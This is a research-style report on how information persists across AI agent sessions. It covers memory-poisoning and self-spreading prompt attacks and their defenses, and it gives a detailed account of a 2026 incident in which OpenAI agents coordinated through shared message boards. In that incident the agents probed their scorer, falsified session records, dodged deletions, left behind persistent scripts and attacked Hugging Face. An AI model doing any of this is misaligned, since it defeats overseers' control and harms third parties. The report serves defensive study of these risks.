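In an early demonstration, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker a large advantage by assuming they could add records directly to the agent's memory or reference documents. It tested agents for driving, question answering and health records. The planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store and affected the agent only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase. When it did, the agents retrieved the planted records 82% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%, so an operator who checked only those would probably have noticed nothing.

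A year later, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the attacker didn't need direct access. Its attack, MINJA, used only requests that any user can make. These requests led the agent to create and store misleading records itself, such as ones that directed questions about one patient to another patient's data. On average, 98.2% of attempts produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led to the wrong reasoning.

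The MINJA attack requires all users to share one memory, so giving each user a separate memory would block its simplest version. Other users' records can also crowd out the planted records. In one set of hospital data, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on two other datasets.

More recent attacks need only a web page, email or document that the agent reads while working. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier study, *Zombie Agents*, in which malicious web pages caused agents with web search to store instructions that changed their later behavior.

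*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways for untrusted content to enter an agent's memory. The content can contain a direct command to remember something. The agent may have standing instructions to save whatever looks useful. The harness may include the content when it summarizes a long conversation. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes the attacker's step.

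They tested these attacks on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, both running the same model. The planted instruction entered memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

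The difference comes from how the two systems write and read memory. HERMES saves information more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of every session, whereas an OpenClaw agent has to search for an entry. Both features make HERMES more helpful on long projects. The percentages may not carry over to other models, and many of the tests gave the agent the planted text directly instead of having it find the text with a tool.

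### Following one poisoned result

In *MemoryDojo*, Microsoft and Rensselaer researchers (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with five memory systems. They added malicious text to a single tool result, then had the agent continue with a series of ordinary tasks, each in a fresh session. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the text caused the attacker's intended behavior in at least one later session in 15–46% of the series, depending on the memory system. After the researchers optimized the text for each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

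Four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the malicious text in nearly every series. One of them, Graphiti, did so 98% of the time but retrieved it in only 33% of later sessions. Graphiti's search returns short facts about how things are related. In one case the researchers inspected, those facts left out the malicious text even though the full record contained it. A memory system can therefore store malicious text reliably and still be fairly safe because of how it searches.

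Agents also don't always act on an entry they retrieve. Before optimization, they did what the attacker wanted in roughly a quarter of the sessions that retrieved the text, and in only 14% for one system. *AgentCanary* (2026) suggests that agents could resist such text much better, because many appeared to trust whatever they found in memory without checking it again.

A fuller memory gave some protection. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the malicious text affected at most about 5% of later tasks. One system, Letta, had no affected tasks, but another, Memora, had at least one affected session in 45% of the series. The 45% figure matters more for a harm that needs to happen only once, such as sending out a customer list.

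The malicious text could also multiply. If an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may save a record of its actions that repeats the instruction. With the optimized text, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious text retrieved at least one of these later entries. An operator who deleted only the original entry would have left the copies in place.

A memory can become harmful even if it was correct when the agent saved it. In an example from *MemSecBench* (2026), an agent that helps a company take on new suppliers stores a temporary instruction without its time limit. In later sessions, the agent treats it as a permanent rule until somebody corrects the memory.

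### One false note in a benefits office

*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that approved or denied welfare claims based on income and household size. After ten claims, the researchers added a false policy note to the agent's memory saying that it should deny low-income applicants from one region. The agent then wrongly denied every targeted applicant who should have qualified, though these applicants had no contact with its memory. This happened with a small open model and with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o.

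The small model's overall accuracy fell from 91% to 56%, a drop that somebody would probably notice. The damage was less visible in a second test with a more complicated policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 92.5%, but its wrongful denial rate in the targeted region rose from zero to 75%.

All the claims in each test shared one conversation memory, so the experiment doesn't show that the note would survive a reset. If the operator had started each claim with an empty memory, the note could have affected at most one decision. When an agent's cases don't depend on one another, clearing its memory between them is probably an easy and effective protection against this attack, as long as the policy comes from a file that the agent can't change.

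Hossain and colleagues also tested a filter that checked each entry before it reached memory. It rejected outside text that looked like a policy change and any text that told the agent to deny a particular group. The filter stopped the attack completely in the simple test and took a small fraction of a millisecond per entry. Under the complicated policy, 17% of the targeted decisions were still wrong with GPT-4o-mini. The filter looks for fixed word patterns, so an attacker could get around it by rewording the note.

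More sophisticated filters have a similar problem. Dash and colleagues tested four existing detectors of malicious instructions. The best one caught 84% of the attacks with recognizable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of the attacks that looked like ordinary information. An example of the second kind is a document stating that employees normally re-enter their Wi-Fi password on a certain website, with nothing in the wording to show that the website belongs to an attacker.

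A more promising defense is to record where each memory came from and limit what it can authorize. An agent could then remember the Wi-Fi document but still refuse to send a password to an address it knows only from that document. With this approach, the agent doesn't have to work out whether a plausible statement is true. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks on undefended agents succeeded 51–61% of the time, even when as many as eight sessions passed between the poisoning and its effect, and never succeeded against a defense of this kind. In a separate test with four published attacks, the defended agents completed as many ordinary tasks as the undefended ones. The defense's designers ran these tests themselves.

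### Files, settings and accounts

Ordinary files can preserve an agent's mistakes even if nobody intended the files to serve as memory. *No Reset* (2026) found that agents working through a sequence of tasks increasingly wrote scripts to process information, and that these scripts remained available for later tasks. Suppose an agent writes a script that reads only the first five pages of a contact list because the list has five pages at the time. If the list grows to six pages, a later session that reuses the script will miss everyone on page six, even if it remembers nothing about the earlier task.

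Some files take effect before the model reads anything. Anthropic received reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, loaded a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Any commands in the settings ran immediately. Anyone able to add a file to the project could therefore affect the next session on any machine that opened it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's approval before loading the settings.

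Agents also fail to reverse temporary changes to settings. In a test from *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user asked an agent to reduce screen motion for a video-editing session. The calendar showed when the session would end, but agents didn't arrange to restore the setting. In 64% of such temporary requests across ten models, agents had no plan to undo the change. Reduced motion is harmless, but an agent that opens a firewall "for this afternoon" could make the same mistake.

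Changes to accounts can be more serious because other systems act on them. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help desk agent investigating why a user, Bob, can't log in. The agent reads a false support log entry saying Bob is an administrator, gives him administrator rights and saves a note that he has them. In a later session, the agent reads the note and trusts Bob's requests. If the operator then deletes the agent's memory, the note disappears, but Bob keeps his rights.

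Restricting the agent's network access doesn't necessarily close this route. In a case an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, a malicious file contained instructions for the desktop agent Cowork to upload a user's documents with the attacker's access key. The agent's network rules allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork needs to reach. The documents ended up in the attacker's account, so deleting the agent's virtual machine would not have removed them. Anthropic now checks the key as well as the destination, and accepts only the key issued for that session.

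### Caches, shared services and web pages

A cache keeps copies of things that programs have requested, such as software packages, so that later programs get them faster. If one session can put a file in the cache and another can fetch it, the first can leave messages for the second. Even a cache that doesn't let sessions add files may carry information, because a later session can sometimes tell which items an earlier one requested. Twenty items that are each either present or absent can represent about a million different messages, which is enough for a short password or a choice between plans but too little for a stolen database.

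Information can survive in shared services such as package caches, which operators easily overlook because they think of them as background infrastructure. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) reports that agents in the OpenAI incident of 2026 used shared infrastructure to preserve their discoveries. Giving every session its own cache would close this route, but sessions would have to download the same packages repeatedly.

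Public web pages are harder to control because the operator doesn't own the storage. An operator can delete every file on the agent's machine but can't remove a comment the agent posted on someone else's site. The operator can only stop agents from posting or stop later sessions from visiting the page. Blocking posts prevents messages from the operator's own agents but not text planted by outsiders.

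### Jobs that keep going

Unlike the other routes, a scheduled job can start the later session itself. *Reachability, Not Observation* points out that an agent may look inactive while a job it created is scheduled to wake it with a message it wrote earlier. An operator who checks only for running programs would miss that job.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, agents created such jobs in response to fairly ordinary requests. A researcher asked the agent Ash to add a timestamp to a file and watch whether the file became out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but left both scripts running. In another test, two agents had instructions to reply to each other's messages.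 They ended the exchange on their own after about an hour, but one of them had also created a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

What an agent reads during a scheduled background check can also end up in its long-term memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines agents that read misleading posts during these checks. If the user later asked the agent, in general terms, to save what it had learned, the agent could store the misleading material, which could then reappear in other sessions even though the user might never have seen the posts.

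It is also safer for an operator to end every session and cancel every job before deleting the stored state, because an agent that still has the deleted information in its context could save it again. After a researcher complained about a breach of privacy, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said that the record was gone. It could still recognize the researcher in another conversation because the names remained in its current context.

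### Prompts that spread between agents

Information can survive in other agents' contexts even if every session is short. For example, agent A can send a message to agent B before A's session ends, and B can then send it to a new session of A.

A self-spreading prompt gets each agent that reads it to pass it on. The best-known demonstration is Morris II, named after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the demonstration used simulated email assistants and 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. The assistants stored incoming emails and consulted them when drafting new ones. A planted email could make an assistant copy the planted text and private information into its own messages. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the attack's success rate stayed near 100% with Claude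 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. This was a controlled experiment, with no observed spread through public email.

Whether a prompt like this dies out depends on how quickly it spreads and how quickly operators remove it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that ordinary computer viruses likewise persist only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. In one Morris II configuration, about one in five messages that an assistant generated compromised a new assistant. If an assistant sent ten such messages before its operator cleaned it, it would compromise two others on average, and the outbreak would double each round. If the operator cleaned it after four messages, it would compromise an average of 0.8 others, and 100 infected assistants would shrink to about 11 after ten rounds.

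Frequent wipes could therefore stop an outbreak even if nobody detects the prompt. But the operator would have to clear the stored emails as well as the context, or the assistant would retrieve the planted email again and the count would start over. Few users would accept losing their stored emails after every fourth message.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes a simulation called Agent Smith, in which a malicious image in one agent's memory spread through conversations between pairs of agents to almost every agent in groups of up to a million. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a prompt that gets an agent to add it to a configuration file. The harness loads this file at the start of every session, so a fresh context gives no protection. Having each agent rephrase the prompt made it harder for exact-match filters to detect, but the prompt also lost some of its meaning each time, which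 limited how far it spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that moved between different agent frameworks through stored files, without human action.

The same mathematics applies when agents can start other agents. If each agent tries to start eight more, the population can keep growing whenever the harness approves more than one request in eight. A harness that refused 85% of requests would still allow an average of 1.2 new agents per existing agent. *Reachability, Not Observation* found in simulations that a cap on the total number of agents stopped the growth even when the approval rate was too high. A shared budget for all helpers, like Docker's, has a similar effect.

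### People and training data

A person can unknowingly carry information past every technical barrier. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the access keys stored on the machine and send them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts.

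The instruction reached the model as a user message, so little marked it as suspicious. The same could happen between two sessions of one agent. If the agent ends the first session with a list of recommended next steps, the user may well paste that list into the next one. An operator can't erase what the user remembers, but can limit what the later session can do with the instruction, for example by denying it access to the keys.

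In the Anthropic test, the prompt could also have moved from people back to agents. When the researchers shared it in the company's Slack, a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The researchers added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the slowest route and the hardest to clean. If a developer trains a new model on records of past sessions, habits from those sessions may become part of the model. Deleting the original containers doesn't help once the developer has copied the records. A single session probably has little influence, but a habit that appears in thousands of sessions is more likely to survive. The developer can prevent this by leaving suspicious records out of the training data, but has to recognize them first.

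### An accidental notice board

Agents can also start coordinating through a shared place without any attack or failure. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a project at the software consultancy Thoughtworks in which ten engineers used coding agents to build a system for managing airline disruptions. All the agents worked in one repository. They had instructions to write plans for their parts of the work, keep the plans up to date and save their changes there often. The engineers had introduced the frequent saving to catch errors early.

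The saved changes included the agents' plans, so each agent could see what the others were doing. One agent was building a search for ways to recover from a disruption, while another was building a checker for whether a recovery plan was valid. The search agent noted in its plan where it would need the finished checker. When an agent marked a line as in progress, the others left that work alone, and when the agent finished, they found notes on how it had done the work. Nobody had designed this coordination, but the engineers noticed it and began to rely on it. They could tell an agent to watch the repository and connect its work to another component as soon as that component arrived.

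The coordination faded after another practical change. Frequent saving was overloading the automatic tests, so the engineers told the agents to share their work only after completing a larger piece. The agents could still write plans, and the repository still stored them, but updates no longer arrived often enough to be useful. Edwards-Alexander doubted that he could reliably get the agents to coordinate this way again.

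The repository would have worked just as well for a plan that the engineers didn't want. "Checker finished, notes below" and "these tests are easy to fool, notes below" are both a few lines in a file that every agent reads. The objection among Anthropic's research agents spread in much the same way, through a shared notebook. In both cases, the agents had permission to write what they wrote, so a rule based on permissions couldn't have been used to separate the useful message from the unwanted one.

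Closing the channels that carry information past a reset would remove the agent's usefulness along with the risk. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) explains that without lasting files and records, an agent has to keep reconstructing its situation from limited information, and small errors build up over a long task. In the tool inventory from *Reachability, Not Observation*, the six kinds of effect that survived a reset were also the ones through which the agent delivered its work. A coding agent, for example, couldn't deliver code if it were prevented from leaving anything for a later session.

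## What happened in 2026 when isolated agents found a shared place to write?

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to isolate from one another left messages in two shared places. One was an internal server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of the agents that used it went on to attack Hugging Face. The other was a nearly abandoned German wiki. These cases come close to testing limits on memory and runtime, though nobody designed them as experiments. In the first, OpenAI erased the messages at one point, and at another point something stopped many of the sessions. In the second, each session seems to have lasted only about an hour.

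### Notes on a package server

OpenAI's agents worked in separate containers, but many of them installed software from the same server and used the same login. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents started finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI found that the agents didn't have to exploit any flaw to leave notes, because the shared login already let them write to the server.

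The company had several chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. The next day, responders traced a security alert to agents in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test, and found that they were using the server as a message board. The responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4, agents sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working.

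OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and paused several tests. On July 6, it switched to a new server. It told METR that the switch had erased all the messages. OpenAI also removed the shared login and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

### A new board within a day

The first sessions in METR's data started at about 9 p.m. UTC on July 7. About three hours later, an agent had reached the public internet. After 19 hours, agents were leaving messages on the new server by a different method than before. That evening, an agent that didn't know about those messages started a second board, which soon became the main one. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

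The wipe had removed the old messages but left the model unchanged. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels, which training then reinforced. Typically, one agent wrote a note in a shared place, either as extra memory or to test the system. Another agent found the note and inferred that other agents were present.

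In one training run for this model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, became much more common. OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving notes and looking for them grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together through an official tool.

Agents also reinvented smaller conventions. On July 9, one agent set up a mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and this time it spread. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably too weak to keep working out a complex plan from scratch without being caught. But leaving a note is simple, and once agents could share notes, only one of them had to work out the complex parts.

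The measures of July 6 still delayed the agents' return to administrator access. Agents didn't regain it until July 13, five and a half days after the new sessions began, and they needed a different flaw to do it. OpenAI had made its repairs at the same time as the wipe, so the wipe alone may not explain the delay. The agents recovered their means of communication much faster than their access.

### From the board to Hugging Face

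OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and about 1,200 of them had used the main board by the end of July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

The agents on the board soon worked out how to calculate the hidden pieces of data, called flags, without solving the tasks. METR believes they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine the record of each session and reject any flag obtained this way, although OpenAI wasn't using such a check.

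New agents picked up the same mistaken belief from the board, which undercut one argument for forgetting, that a fresh session starts without the mistaken beliefs of earlier ones. The belief motivated much of what followed. Agents tried to alter the records of their own sessions, then turned to Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about the scorer. METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer.

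On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, an agent ran its own command on one of the servers, and by about midnight agents had administrator-level access to a group of them. In its final count, OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

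The main board had existed for about 65 hours when the first command ran. If OpenAI had wiped the server once a day, it would have done so at least twice by then. Those wipes would probably have slowed the attack without ending it, because agents that ran for days could have reposted the information from their own contexts and files. The wipe on July 6 happened while the cybersecurity tests were paused, so few agents could restore what it removed.

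### A successor with a larger budget

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours after its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and current projects. The new agent saw from the file that it didn't need to inspect one piece of source code, because PHASEONE10841 had already done so. PHASEONE10841 also passed on the mistaken belief about the scorer.

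The successor became one of the board's main organizers. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents.

This counts against relying on a runtime limit alone. The budget restricted what PHASEONE10841 could do but not how long the project could continue. The handover took only a few messages, and PHASEONE10841 still had some budget left afterward.

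The gap in budgets also made some agents useful to others. As described earlier, when an experiment was likely to ruin the run of the agent that tried it, coordinators recruited agents that were almost out of budget. If every session had been equally short, there would have been no long-running coordinators, although many more agents would have had little to lose.

### Scripts that report after the agent has stopped

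An agent's session normally ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the answer is scored. On July 9, an agent on the board proposed that before submitting, agents could leave behind a script to detect the scorer and send details to the board.

Several early scripts ran by accident, and their authors posted apologies. A few worked, and on July 11 one of them revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents could use this to design better scripts. Together, the agents learned about the scorer, which the end of each session had kept them from doing individually.

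Agents that left these scripts got nothing in return. One reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it wouldn't see the result after it exited but that leaving the script would be altruistic. An agent that cared only about reward within its own session would have no reason to leave one, and some reason not to, since a faulty script could interfere with its own score. METR didn't investigate how training produced this willingness to help. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

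Two agents made the same kind of arrangement to protect a file on the server. Each would run a script that checked for the file and restored it if it disappeared. METR thinks they wanted the file to survive even if one of them crashed or exited. If an operator had deleted the file without stopping both scripts, it might have reappeared moments later.

METR also found a message that a background script had posted about three and a half hours after the last recorded step of the agent that wrote it. The agent was probably still running, and the end of its record is missing. But its container may also have kept running after the agent stopped, which would be the same failure as an OpenClaw service that keeps running after its session ends.

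### Resets that left the messages behind

During the tests, some containers crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's memory of what it had done since then. Its messages stayed on the board, and one agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

METR estimates that resets erased around 3–4% of what these agents did after finding the board. The agents adapted quickly, and some began backing up their notes on the board to recover them after a reset. One built a system that automatically posted regular signals, so other agents could tell the container had reset when the signals stopped. Another wrongly predicted a wave of resets and persuaded other agents to speed up their experiments in preparation.

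Other agents wanted a reset because they had seen flags that they thought would disqualify them. They hoped that going back to an earlier state would remove the evidence from their records. METR found no sign that any agent had managed to trigger a reset deliberately by July 13. One volunteer tried a risky method and never came back, and the others then warned against repeating it.

These resets were milder than starting each session with nothing, because they returned an agent to an earlier point in its work. They also happened at unpredictable times, whereas an operator could schedule wipes for the end of each task. Still, an agent that can reread its notes a few minutes after a reset loses very little.

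### The stop on July 12

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, and activity there fell sharply. All eleven agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by early that morning.

Nobody has publicly explained why the agents stopped. METR thinks some outside process killed them unexpectedly, because two batches that had started at different times stopped together and the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. It didn't check the final steps of their sessions to confirm this. METR also attributes part of the fall in activity to disappointing results, since the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of stopping the coordinators.

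The attack continued at a lower level. That afternoon, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face's servers. Shortly before 1 a.m. on July 13, almost a day after the stop, they downloaded private source code. By then, a different agent was coordinating some of the work. The attack ended later that day, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. One agent posted on the board that a credential no longer worked, and others waited for the service to come back.

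| Date | What ended | What remained | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | The messages, the shared login and administrator access to the package server | The model's trained habits | Left new messages 19 hours after sessions resumed, but took five and a half days to become administrators again |
| July 12 | Many sessions, including those of the main coordinators | The server, its messages, stolen credentials and the other agents | Continued the attack with much less activity |
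| July 13 | Access to Hugging Face | The server and its messages | Attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 |

The July 12 stop is encouraging for operators who want to end sessions from outside, but it differs from an ordinary runtime limit. Many agents had budgets that let them run for several days, so the incident provides no direct evidence about 20-minute sessions. The stop also hit many agents at once. When sessions end at different times, another agent is usually around to take over, as PHASEONE10841's successor did. When they all end together without warning, agents can hand over only what they have already written down, which in this case was a great deal.

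### A different model picks up the material

On July 13, agents stole a key from the package server that let them create administrator accounts. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a part of the server anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a program running on the server in the meantime.

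Neither limiting memory nor limiting runtime would have prevented this by itself. The agents that used the key started with no memory of the theft, which had happened six days earlier. Resetting their contexts couldn't have removed what they used, because it was on the server. Wiping the server between July 13 and July 19 would have removed that copy, but agents had also stored files in an outside company's account.

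A later set of agents also found the old message board. Agents in the first wave had started adding cryptographic signatures to some messages to prove who sent them, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. METR found that the later agents adopted the same method, but it didn't study them further because they appeared after the period it had agreed to investigate.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.

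### What METR could not see

METR investigated the period from June 26 to July 13, but it saw the record of only one agent from before OpenAI wiped the first board on July 6. It can therefore say little about how that board worked or what agents lost in the wipe. For the following week, METR had about 1,300 session records, which it believes account for over 95% of relevant activity by agents on the main board, though many records had gaps. A small share of the agents' communication took place elsewhere.

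The records were so long that METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled its investigators. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 records, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

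Two other gaps matter more for assessing memory and runtime limits. OpenAI removed the exact size of the agents' budgets and the frequency of resets from the published report. METR didn't consider these details important to its conclusions, but without them outside readers can't tell how participation changed with session length. Access to the internal model was also restricted after the incident, so METR couldn't rerun the tests with shorter sessions or without a shared server.

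### An hour at a time on a German wiki

The second case comes closer to testing short sessions. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four researchers published on September 4, 2026, documents thousands of messages by AI agents on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German wiki. People had edited the wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the company later confirmed this.

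The agents had to look up facts on the web in timed rounds, usually five. They had permission to read websites but not to write to them. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes to answer the first question, then waited 43 and a half minutes for the next. Agents could have as little as 13 seconds to answer later questions, so seeing the questions in advance was a large advantage.

According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a company blog post about the investigation, each agent ran for less than an hour and shared no memory with the others. Some probably ran slightly longer, since the first question and the wait alone took 59 minutes in the example. The instructions didn't mention any other agents.

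The agents first wrote to the wiki on May 24, posting lists of useful links. On June 16, they began addressing one another directly. An agent might post the sequence of questions it had received so far and ask any agent further along to add the next ones. Because several agents could get the same sequence, an answer one agent left could help another that started later.

Agents also tried to learn when their sessions would end. One started a program that increased a counter on an outside website about every 1.5 seconds, so the last number would show how long the container had lasted before it shut down. Another agent warned that "session dies after answer", meaning the answer to the fifth question, and advised others to post what they had learned to the wiki before answering.

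This advice shows how agents can plan around a predictable ending. An agent that knows which action will end its session can leave a message just before taking it. An unpredictable ending would make this harder, although agents could respond by posting each finding immediately.

A technique could also spread within an hour. On June 20, an agent described a way around one of its network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that the method had worked. Other agents tried to predict upcoming questions or posed as the wiki's moderators.

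The projects on the wiki were still much smaller than those on the package server. METR thinks the ambitious projects on the package server were possible partly because some agents could run for many days, and no agent on the wiki could have coordinated hundreds of others for that long. This is some evidence that shorter sessions limit what a group can do. But the wiki agents had easier work that didn't involve hacking, and they may have been running different models, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from session length.

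### Deleting pages one at a time

A human moderator started removing the agents' posts on June 2. On June 19, an agent noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ, so that the page would be among the last deleted, and posted a notice telling others where to find it.

The deletions didn't end the activity. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits in the week beginning June 16. Deleting pages one at a time gives agents a chance to move the contents, which they didn't have when OpenAI's server was replaced.

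It is unclear how so many agents ended up at the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the agents may have been in training, and that training taught later versions of the model the wiki's address. noze prefers the explanation that agents with the same training might make the same choice when they look for somewhere to write, much as two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station.

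An operator's best response depends on which explanation is correct. If the model learned the address, the developer could keep such sessions out of the training data, and later agents would probably no longer know it. If the agents each chose the wiki independently, blocking it might just send them all to the next most obvious place. Neither Willison nor noze had access to the agents' reasoning, which could help settle the question.

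Activity stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a few edits on July 1 and 2. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first viewed the wiki on June 21, so the researchers think the company probably intervened. If it did, this is another case in which outside intervention worked after deleting the messages had failed.

### How many posts, and how many agents?

The published counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* cites the researchers' figures of roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on that wiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DSEWiki, probably as a simplification. The true total may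 be higher because DSEWiki doesn't keep the history of very short edits and some deleted pages can't be recovered.

The posts carried about 3,700 different names. The number of agents may differ, because agents chose their own names, and one agent could use several or share a name with another. If each name belonged to one agent, the average would be about five posts per agent, compared with almost 60 on the main board of the package server. That difference would fit with the shorter sessions.

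The researchers could see only what the agents wrote in public, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. They believe these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but the two cases aren't fully independent. The first observed attempt to edit a public wiki was on May 11, one day before the first note on the package server. Both groups also came from the same company and may have had similar training.

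### OpenAI's response

OpenAI didn't disclose the wiki activity until Reuters reported it in September. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company then called it an instance of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed. OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish its own framework, but it didn't say when it had learned about the wiki.

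Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in a report on that incident. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI objected to describing the wiki activity as hacking and said it hadn't been able to review the researchers' report before publication.

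The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but did not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the case.

### Similar cases at other laboratories

In cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, separate agents turned a public GitHub repository into a shared message board, where they left instructions and files that later agents used. Most of them ran Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI's training may explain why its own agents were so quick to use improvised message boards, but it can't explain the same behavior in Anthropic's model. As on OpenAI's package server, the material remained available after the sessions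 that produced it had ended. Unlike these agents, the ones in Anthropic's shared notebook case had permission to write where they did.

In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes a possible parallel at Google DeepMind, where a group of agents working on math problems started cheating and counter-cheating. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks such incidents will become more likely as models improve. He is particularly worried that agents could develop misaligned goals through communication systems they create.

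On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 12 more websites with similar posts, apparently also by OpenAI's agents. Researchers can find such posts only on sites the public can read. Outsiders learned about the messages on OpenAI's internal package server only because the agents that wrote them had broken into another company.

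## What do the defenders lose when the agent forgets?

Clearing an agent's memory can remove text that an attacker planted there, but it can also remove information the defenders need. An agent that starts every session with no memory can't notice that today's request completes a project it helped with last week. It also loses any correction or restriction that a user gave it only in conversation.

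### Three harmless requests

Suppose somebody wants to steal a company's payroll data and uses a coding agent in three separate sessions. In the first, they ask which programs can read the payroll database. In the second, they ask for a script that saves a database table as a compressed file. In the third, they ask for a job that uploads a file to an outside address every night. Engineers make all of these requests in their ordinary work, so the agent has no good reason to refuse any of them. The agent's forgetting doesn't hinder the attacker, who remembers the plan and combines the results.

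A record covering all three sessions would make the plan easier to detect. Suppose 1 in 100 harmless users makes each request, independently. Blocking one of these requests would affect 1% of harmless users, while blocking only people who make all three would affect one in a million. Real requests aren't independent, since an engineer who sets up backups might make all three, but the combination is still much stronger evidence than any single request.

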